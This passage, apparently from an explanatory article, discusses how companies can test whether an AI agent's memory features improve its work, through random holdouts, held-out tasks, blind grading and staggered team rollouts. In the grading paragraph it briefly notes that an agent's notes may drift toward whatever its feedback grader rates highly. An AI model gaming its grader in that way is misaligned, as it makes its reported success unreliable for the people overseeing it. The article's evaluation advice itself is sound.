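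Before-and-after comparisons are especially risky because so much else changes between measurements. Dreaming at first supported Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, as The Decoder reported, and Anthropic's documentation now also lists three versions of Fable 5. On the database questions, moving from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 raised the score without memory by 0.091, half as much as adding memory to Opus 5.5 did. A customer that changed models between two measurements could easily attribute the new model's improvement to its notes.

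Other features can have the same effect. Anthropic announced "outcomes" alongside dreaming. With outcomes, a separate grader checks an agent's work against a rubric and returns it for another attempt. Anthropic says this raised task success by up to 10 points in its tests, so a customer that adopted both features at once could not tell which one had helped. Developers can also choose to review dreaming's changes before they take effect, and if they correct the notes, part of any improvement is due to their corrections.

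Large samples of real use do not by themselves show whether an agent's reasoning improves over repeated sessions. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, mainly to study how people use the agent, including whether people without coding experience can direct it through complex work. The sample averages fewer than two sessions per person, so it cannot show how one person's agent changed over those months. A longer record of each user would still mix the agent's learning with the user's, because people get better at giving instructions.

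None of these reports follows one deployed agent for weeks or months alongside a copy with memory turned off, and all the figures come from Anthropic or its customers.

### Comparisons that an operator could run

A company that operates an agent can collect better evidence from its own work. The most direct method is to send a random share of real tasks to a copy of the agent with memory turned off. The selection has to be random because programmers would otherwise keep the difficult tasks for the agent that has memory of the project.

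Suppose the agent handles 200 tasks a week for half a year, and the company sends 10% of them to the copy. The agent succeeds on 75% of its 4,680 tasks and the copy on 70% of its 520. The gain is 5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4 points in each direction, so memory probably helped. The company would find it much harder to establish whether the gain grew. If it compares the gain in the first three months with the gain in the last three, the change is uncertain by about 8 points in each direction. Sending half of all tasks to the copy would reduce that to about 5. These margins assume that results are independent, so they are too narrow when one bad note can affect many tasks.

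The copy does worse work than the usual agent, so in this example the company would have about 26 more failures than if the usual agent had done every task. The company must also keep records of ordinary requests, including what users typed, for longer than the work requires, which creates a privacy problem. It should also tell users that the agent will sometimes have no memory of them.

To measure a trend, the company can apply the saved-copy design to a private set of held-out tasks. For example, it could save 60 old faults, each with the code as it stood then, and test each month's notes on them. It must exclude the test sessions from any review of past sessions, such as dreaming. Dreaming leaves the original memory store intact, so the company can test the old and new stores on the same tasks and obtain many pairs like the one from Mt. Moon.

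Preparing such a set takes skilled staff time, and every run uses tokens. Real tasks may also contain customers' names, messages or account details. Under the European Union's data-protection law, people can often demand that a company delete their data, which is difficult to reconcile with a test that must stay unchanged for a year. Staff can replace the personal details with invented ones, but this may make the task easier.

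A company that freezes the model's version forgoes any gains from a better model, and may have to switch anyway when the vendor retires the old one. It can instead log every change to the model, prompts and tools, and, each time the model changes, run the held-out tasks on both the old and new models, each with memory on and off. The log doesn't need to contain personal data, but rerunning old tasks sends customers' information through another model, and a new vendor may store it under different terms.

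Blind grading requires hiding the label and removing phrases that reveal which version wrote an answer, such as "As you prefer." If an expert needs 15 minutes per answer, 500 answers take 125 hours. The expert also reads confidential work that few people would otherwise see, which is a serious obstacle for a law firm or a hospital. A model can grade more cheaply, but it should not be the grader that gives the agent feedback during its work, because the agent's notes may come to describe what that grader rates highly.

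Randomly assigning single tasks works badly when a team shares one memory and its members discuss what the agent has told them. The company can instead introduce memory to one team at a time, in random order. If six teams start a month apart, the company can compare each month's results from the teams with memory to those from the teams still waiting. A new model that reaches all the teams on the same day affects both groups, although it may help one more than the other.

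The last team waits five months for a tool that may be useful, and with only six teams, one unusual team can distort the result. Each team also needs its own memory store, or the early teams' notes will reach the others, along with private information. Monthly success rates by team can become a way to monitor employees, so the company should decide beforehand who may see them. Once all six teams have memory, there is no team left to compare them with, so the company needs to turn memory off for a random share of tasks to find out whether the gain keeps growing.
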